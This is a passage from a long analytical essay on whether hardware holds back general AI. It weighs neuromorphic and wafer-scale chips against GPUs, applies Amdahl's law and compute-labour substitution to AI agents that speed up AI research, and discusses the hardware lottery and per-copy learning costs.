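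Manufacturing is harder to judge because neither NIST nor Great Sky has published what share of devices work on a large wafer. Shainline says that the detectors, which are simple strips of wire, are rarely faulty, and that the factory needs only old, inexpensive equipment. A neural network can also tolerate a few dead synapses. But a dead LED silences a whole neuron, and a direct optical path can't be rerouted the way Cerebras routes around a faulty core. Engineers also usually run one current through many superconducting devices in series, so a single break can disable a long row.

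The cooling equipment looks more practical. Shainline estimates that a refrigerator for a system with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $6 million, a fifth of the system's cost, which implies a total of about $30 million. Elsewhere in the article, he projects a cost of $30 million for a system with one trillion parameters. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless most of the cost depends little on the number of parameters.

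Great Sky's advertised advantages over GPUs are projections for machines that don't exist. Great Sky's *Intelligence requires its own hardware* gives a cost of $0.01 per million tokens of language-model output, compared with $3 on today's best hardware, and describes its figures as derived from experimental data and published research. The language model used for this comparison has about 70 million times as many parameters as the 1,008-parameter chip. The first products will probably run much smaller models. Shainline wants to start with the video-analysis models that social networks run on every upload, many of which have 1 million to 100 million parameters.

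A finished machine would still need a way to learn. Its weights could be trained on ordinary computers or set by local rules that respond to the photons at each synapse, but such rules have not yet trained a language model on any neuromorphic chip. NIST has shown in detailed simulations that some superconducting networks can learn new tasks on their own after initial training. Shainline acknowledged in 2020 that better hardware would not lead to AGI by itself, and that researchers still needed new ideas about how to train such networks and make them intelligent.

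## Whether hardware is what holds back general intelligence

Better hardware could help AI developers in four ways. It could let them build a model that GPUs can't train. It could make one copy of a model run faster, or let more copies run on the same power and money. It could let researchers try algorithms that GPUs run too badly to be worth testing. A machine can do well on one of these and badly on another, though advocates of new hardware often treat them as one benefit. For the same price, Cerebras's wafers generate text much faster for each user than GPUs do, but they produce less text in total.

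Hardware would prevent AGI only if GPUs can't train a capable enough model or can't run an algorithm that AGI requires. If models are slow or expensive to run, an AGI would be less useful. It could also arrive later, because AI models now do part of the work of developing AI.

### Whether GPUs have stalled

Several engineers behind rival machines expected GPUs to prove inadequate. Toon wrote in 2017 that GPUs were close to the limits of their design, and Tianjic's designers thought in 2019 that a lack of suitable hardware was holding AGI back. Katti and colleagues updated the argument in 2026, basing it on energy and memory.

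The energy argument starts from Koomey's law, the observation that the energy efficiency of computing doubled about every 1.57 years. Katti and colleagues argue that this trend is flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. By their figures an H100 uses 177 femtojoules, which would leave room for less than a twofold improvement. But their figure for Loihi 2 works out to 67 femtojoules, below the supposed floor, although Intel builds the chip from ordinary transistors. The floor therefore depends on what counts as an operation, and Intel's figure appears to include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. GPUs can save energy in similar ways, for example by using numbers with fewer bits.

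The memory argument is that language models grew 240-fold every two years while the memory on each processor only doubled. At that rate, GPT-3's 175 billion weights in 2020 would have grown to 2.4 quintillion by 2026, but growth slowed long before models reached that size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the larger 2026 models whose size is public, has 1.6 trillion weights, about nine times as many as GPT-3.

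AI progress did not slow with it. METR, an independent organisation that studies what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, though none of these figures shows a slowdown. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

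OpenAI has published a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the graph's shape is due to how OpenAI measured perplexity. If the graph is right, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. GPUs can train such models, but the models write many more tokens per answer, which makes the speed and cost of inference more important.

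The companies that have named their hardware all used GPUs or similar chips. In a September 2026 report on its research, OpenAI measured the reinforcement-learning work on its Astra models in GPUs. Google trains its Gemini models on its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, alongside Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Like GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips feed large matrix circuits from HBM. The leading models therefore came from machines that depend on separate memory chips, the weakness that NorthPole, the IPU and the wafer were designed to remove.

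This record is strong evidence against the prediction that GPUs would have stalled by now, but it can't show that GPUs will take AI to AGI. Byrnes thinks an essential algorithm is still missing, though he expects a gaming GPU to be able to run it.

### Amdahl's law and the speed of one copy

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, later a co-founder of Trilogy Systems, pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only so much, because the rest takes as long as before. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times as fast, then

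speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine of which are calculation. A computer that calculates nine times as fast shortens the job to two hours, a fivefold gain. Even if the calculation took no time, the other hour would remain, so the gain can never exceed tenfold.

In Er's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, tokens came up to 14 times as fast and whole tasks finished 5.6 times as fast, which puts token writing at 88 percent of the original time. With that share, other token speeds would give these results:

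| Speed-up of token writing | Speed-up of the whole task |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 4.4 times |
| 14 times | 5.6 times |
| 100 times | 8.0 times |
| Unlimited | 8.7 times |

Increasing the speed-up from 14 to 100 times would require hardware about seven times as fast, but tasks would finish only 1.4 times as fast. If GPT-6 Astra's tasks divide up in the same way, the eightfold speed-up that Nvidia reported for it on GPUs would bring most of the benefit of the wafers.

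The 88 percent is a minimum because it assumes a 14-fold speed-up, the highest that OpenAI claims. If the average speed-up was tenfold, token writing took 91 percent of the original time, and the ceiling rises from 8.7 to 11.5. Developers can also raise the ceiling without new AI chips by speeding up the programs that an agent calls.

Many tasks don't need a faster copy, because several ordinary copies can share the work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before or when a person is waiting for the answer. Er recommends the fast service for a few problems that deserve a researcher's full attention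 and standard processing for routine work that can run in parallel.

### What AI research waits for

If AI models could do most AI research, faster hardware might bring AGI closer simply by making the researchers faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how far its agents have come. In October, they completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Success depends strongly on the kind of work:

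| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 percent |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25 percent |

Faster chips would let an agent retry a failed task sooner, but they would not make each attempt more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 46 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 84 percent of the time. In practice, though, an agent often fails for the same reason each time, and someone has to recognise which attempt worked.

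People still do that checking and choose what to work on. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

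#### Experiments or researchers

Most ideas in AI research have to be tested by experiment, which often means training a model. If an agent spends one hour writing code and the experiment then runs for four hours, making the agent 14 times as fast shortens the cycle from 5 hours to 4.1. OpenAI hopes that fast token generation will allow several rounds of experiments per day, which is therefore realistic only where the experiments are short.

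Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (March 2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme case. Each employee would have 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental work. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would be the likely bottleneck.

How much 900 times the labour would speed up research depends on whether clever researchers can make up for scarce computing. Economists often describe this with the formula

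research output = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is the computing power for experiments, L is the labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. With 900 times the labour and the same computing power, the formula gives:

| ρ | Meaning | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Labour replaces computing easily | about 190 times |
| 0 | An intermediate case | 30 times |
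| −0.4 | Labour replaces computing poorly | 4.8 times |
| −1 | Labour replaces computing very poorly | 2 times |

The last row is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. Nobody knows the right value of ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it from data on four AI companies. Computing and labour could replace each other in one version of its model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models.

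Evidence from inside the companies is also mixed. OpenAI's September report calls computing power "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. The report also says that when new security rules restricted work on the Astra models in August 2026, the GPUs allocated to that work fell by 59 percent within a week. About 85 percent of the lost GPUs went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments ready for them.

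On the other hand, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that extra labour is still useful even though computing power is limited.

METR similarly found that neither training compute nor experiment compute looked like a serious obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Its finding is compatible with Forethought's, since a limit that would hold back progress with 900 times the labour may not do so at present levels.

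METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive in informal polls. Yet the pace of progress only doubled. Amdahl's law is one possible explanation, since speeding up half of the work 12-fold and the rest not at all makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used similar reasoning to conclude from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff produced that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code was as good as the old.

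#### Agents and experiments compete for chips

A chip that is running an agent can't be used for an experiment at the same time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) argued that a company short of computing power should therefore run no AI researchers until their ideas were better than those of the best people. OpenAI has done the opposite. In October its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 per day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The agents are worth the computing power because they write code and monitor training runs, even though people still supply most of the ideas.

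Running agents on special inference chips, such as wafer-scale chips or Groq's processors, could help here by freeing GPUs for training. The benefit would be largest if ρ is negative and computing power limits research, but it would depend much more on how many chips a company can obtain than on how fast each agent runs.

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. A model writes many attempts at a problem, and the training program adjusts its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so faster inference can shorten training. But GPUs can handle large batches of attempts efficiently, so specialized chips would help mainly when each attempt is a long chain of steps that can't run in parallel.

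### How many copies can run

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. In 2022 the cloud company CoreWeave advertised Nvidia's H100 from $2.23 per hour. The chip draws 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs 7 cents per hour, or 3 percent of the rent. Doubling that to cover cooling and other equipment brings it to 6 percent, so a chip that needed no electricity would hardly lower the price of running a copy of an AI.

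Efficiency matters more where an operator can't get enough power at any price. A data centre has a fixed connection to the grid, so chips that use half the energy per token let it run twice as many copies of a model. Headlines in the *‘AI hardware’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website report 400,000 Nvidia chips at OpenAI's first Stargate data centre and 1.2 gigawatts for its campus in Abilene, Texas. That is 3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the site's other equipment.

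If a site of that size held 400,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and each served 100 short conversations with the yardstick model, it could run 40 million copies, each writing 40 tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of context per conversation, only five would fit on each GPU, for a total of 2 million copies. The leading models are bigger than the yardstick, so fewer copies of them could run. Even so, present hardware supplies would allow far more copies of a human-level model than any company has employees, so a shortage of copies is unlikely to prevent the first AGI, though it would limit how much work AGI could do for the rest of the world.

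Katti and colleagues see a much tighter limit on energy. They cite a projection that moving data inside computers will use 10^20 joules per year by around 2035 and approach the world's total energy production a decade later. Reaching 10^20 joules per year, or 3,200 gigawatts, would require building the equivalent of about 2,600 Abilene campuses in nine years. Shortages of equipment and money would stop such growth long before that point. The projection is better evidence that computing can't keep growing as it has than that it will run out of energy in 2035.

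They also argue that the energy a conventional computer spends on moving data grows roughly with the cube of its size. Putting memory beside the processors reduces the exponent from 3 to 2, and stacking memory in three dimensions could reduce it further, to 1.5. Doubling the machine's size would then multiply this energy by 8, 4 or 2.8 respectively. The cubic estimate fits GPU clusters poorly because each GPU has its own memory a few centimetres away. Doubling both the cluster and the model roughly doubles the energy for reading weights.

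#### Memory and packaging

The memory shortage, which is forecast to last at least until the end of 2027, limits how many GPUs companies can build. GPUs also depend on advanced packaging, a step that mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's GPUs, has had trouble expanding its packaging capacity as fast as its customers want.

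Chips that keep everything in SRAM need neither HBM nor this kind of packaging, but they need far more processor silicon. Two Cerebras wafers running the yardstick model produce 36,000 tokens per second in total. The same area of silicon would make about 54 Rubin GPUs, which could produce about 520,000 tokens per second with 100 users each. Both figures are peak ratings, and the comparison leaves out the silicon in the HBM. At ordinary speeds, SRAM machines would relieve the memory shortage but increase the demand on chip factories. Groq's processor avoids part of this problem because Samsung makes it on a process with spare capacity.

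Designs that stack DRAM on the processor, such as Fractile's, would save silicon but would still need memory chips from an industry that is already short of capacity. Neuromorphic chips might save the most power, but nobody has shown this with a large model.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had convolutional networks and the standard method for training them, but conventional processors ran them poorly. Most of the field preferred other methods until around 2012, when GPUs, which were originally designed for video games, made large networks practical.

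Hooker's argument suggests that a better idea could now be overlooked in the same way because it runs poorly on GPUs. GPUs work best with dense, regular matrices and large batches. An algorithm with irregular connections, long chains of small steps or different weights for each copy runs slowly on them, gives disappointing results at small scale and attracts little funding.

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Areas of the human cortex differ in structure according to their tasks, while AI companies use one repeated design for text, images and sound. Seol compares this design to the hippocampus and thinks researchers adopted it everywhere because GPUs made that easy. Seol proposes combining specialised modules for vision, hearing, memory and control instead.

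Most of those modules would run well on GPUs, though. The vision module is a convolutional network, the type that first succeeded on GPUs. Seol's case is therefore mainly about what researchers choose to build, and it gives little reason to think they need another kind of chip.

Seol also describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with about 3,510 transistors. They knew every connection and could simulate every signal. They disabled transistors one by one and found some whose loss stopped only one video game, much as a brain injury might remove one ability. But those transistors did general work that only that game happened to need, and the methods did not reveal how the processor was organised. Likewise, a machine large enough to run a full map of the human brain would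 not by itself show researchers which parts of the map matter for intelligence.

#### Testing an awkward algorithm on GPUs

The lottery has become less severe as GPUs have grown faster. Suppose a new algorithm runs 100 times less efficiently on GPUs than an ordinary network. By the rough formula used for the Good computer, training an ordinary network with GPT-3's size and text takes about 10^23 operations, or 69 days on one Rubin GPU at peak speed. The new algorithm would need 100 Rubin GPUs for the same 69 days. Real training falls short of peak speed and usually needs higher numerical precision, so the true figure might be several hundred GPUs. A large AI company could afford this for a promising idea, but most university groups could not. The lottery now depends mainly on budgets and on researchers' unwillingness to spend them on ideas that are unlikely to succeed.

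Hooker also argues that an idea loses if nobody has written good programs for it. AI agents could reduce the work of writing them, as they did for the software that runs GPT-6 Astra, although they complete only a quarter of such tasks without help.

SpikingBrain, a family of models that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, is a test of how far brain-like ideas can go on GPUs. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. They changed the structure of existing conventional models and continued training them on about 2 percent of the text that a new model would need. The resulting models performed comparably to several open conventional models.

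SpikingBrain is fast because it uses linear attention, which GPUs run well. An ordinary Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. SpikingBrain's smaller model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. On a prompt of 4 million tokens, it started its answer more than 100 times as fast as a conventional model.

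The spikes did not contribute to that speed. SpikingBrain turns each neuron's output into a small whole number representing a spike count, and about 69 percent of the outputs are zero. An event-driven chip could skip the zeros and read less than a third of the weights, but a GPU does most of the multiplications anyway. The energy savings on suitable hardware are only an estimate.

SpikingBrain shows that people can build large spiking language models despite a shortage of neuromorphic chips. Because it inherited most of its abilities from a Transformer, it can't show whether a network that used spikes from the start would learn better. Abreu and colleagues also trained their language model on conventional hardware before running it on Loihi 2. At best, both models matched ordinary ones of similar size, and neither gained an ability that ordinary models lack.

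### Learning during use

Of the remaining candidates, learning after release is the most likely to be something GPUs do badly. If each copy of an AI learned from its own work, as a person does, its weights would gradually become different from those of the other copies, so a GPU could no longer read the weights once and use them for many copies.

On one Rubin GPU, the yardstick model could learn in two ways, with very different costs. Engineers already use a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the main weights alone and stores a small correction for each user. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the correction can be the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. They contain 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full layer, or about 0.8 percent. The alternative is to give every copy a complete set of weights:

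| What each copy has of its own | Copies on one GPU | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its conversation | 100 | 96 | 9,600 |
| A correction of 0.8 percent | 100 | 75 | 7,500 |
| All 70 billion weights | 4 | 67 | 270 |

The figures cover writing text but not calculating the changes. Small corrections add little to the cost of each token, so if they can hold what a copy needs to learn, GPUs are good enough. Giving each copy fully separate weights would make each token about 36 times as expensive. That would be a serious handicap for a commercial service but would not prevent AGI, since a company could still run four such learners on every GPU. Nobody knows whether small corrections would be enough for an AI that keeps learning for years.

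Even if fully separate weights turned out to be necessary, existing machines would not help much. Hala Point, which can learn while it runs, would hold fewer than two copies of the yardstick model. SRAM chips are worse still, since each copy would need 140 of Groq's processors. Learners with private weights need dense, cheap memory that can compute where it stores data. Memristor crossbars could provide this, but Katti and colleagues report that most commercial memories of this family store only one bit per cell. IBM's HERMES, a research chip that computes in phase-change memory, is still limited by variation between cells and by the small number of weights it can hold.
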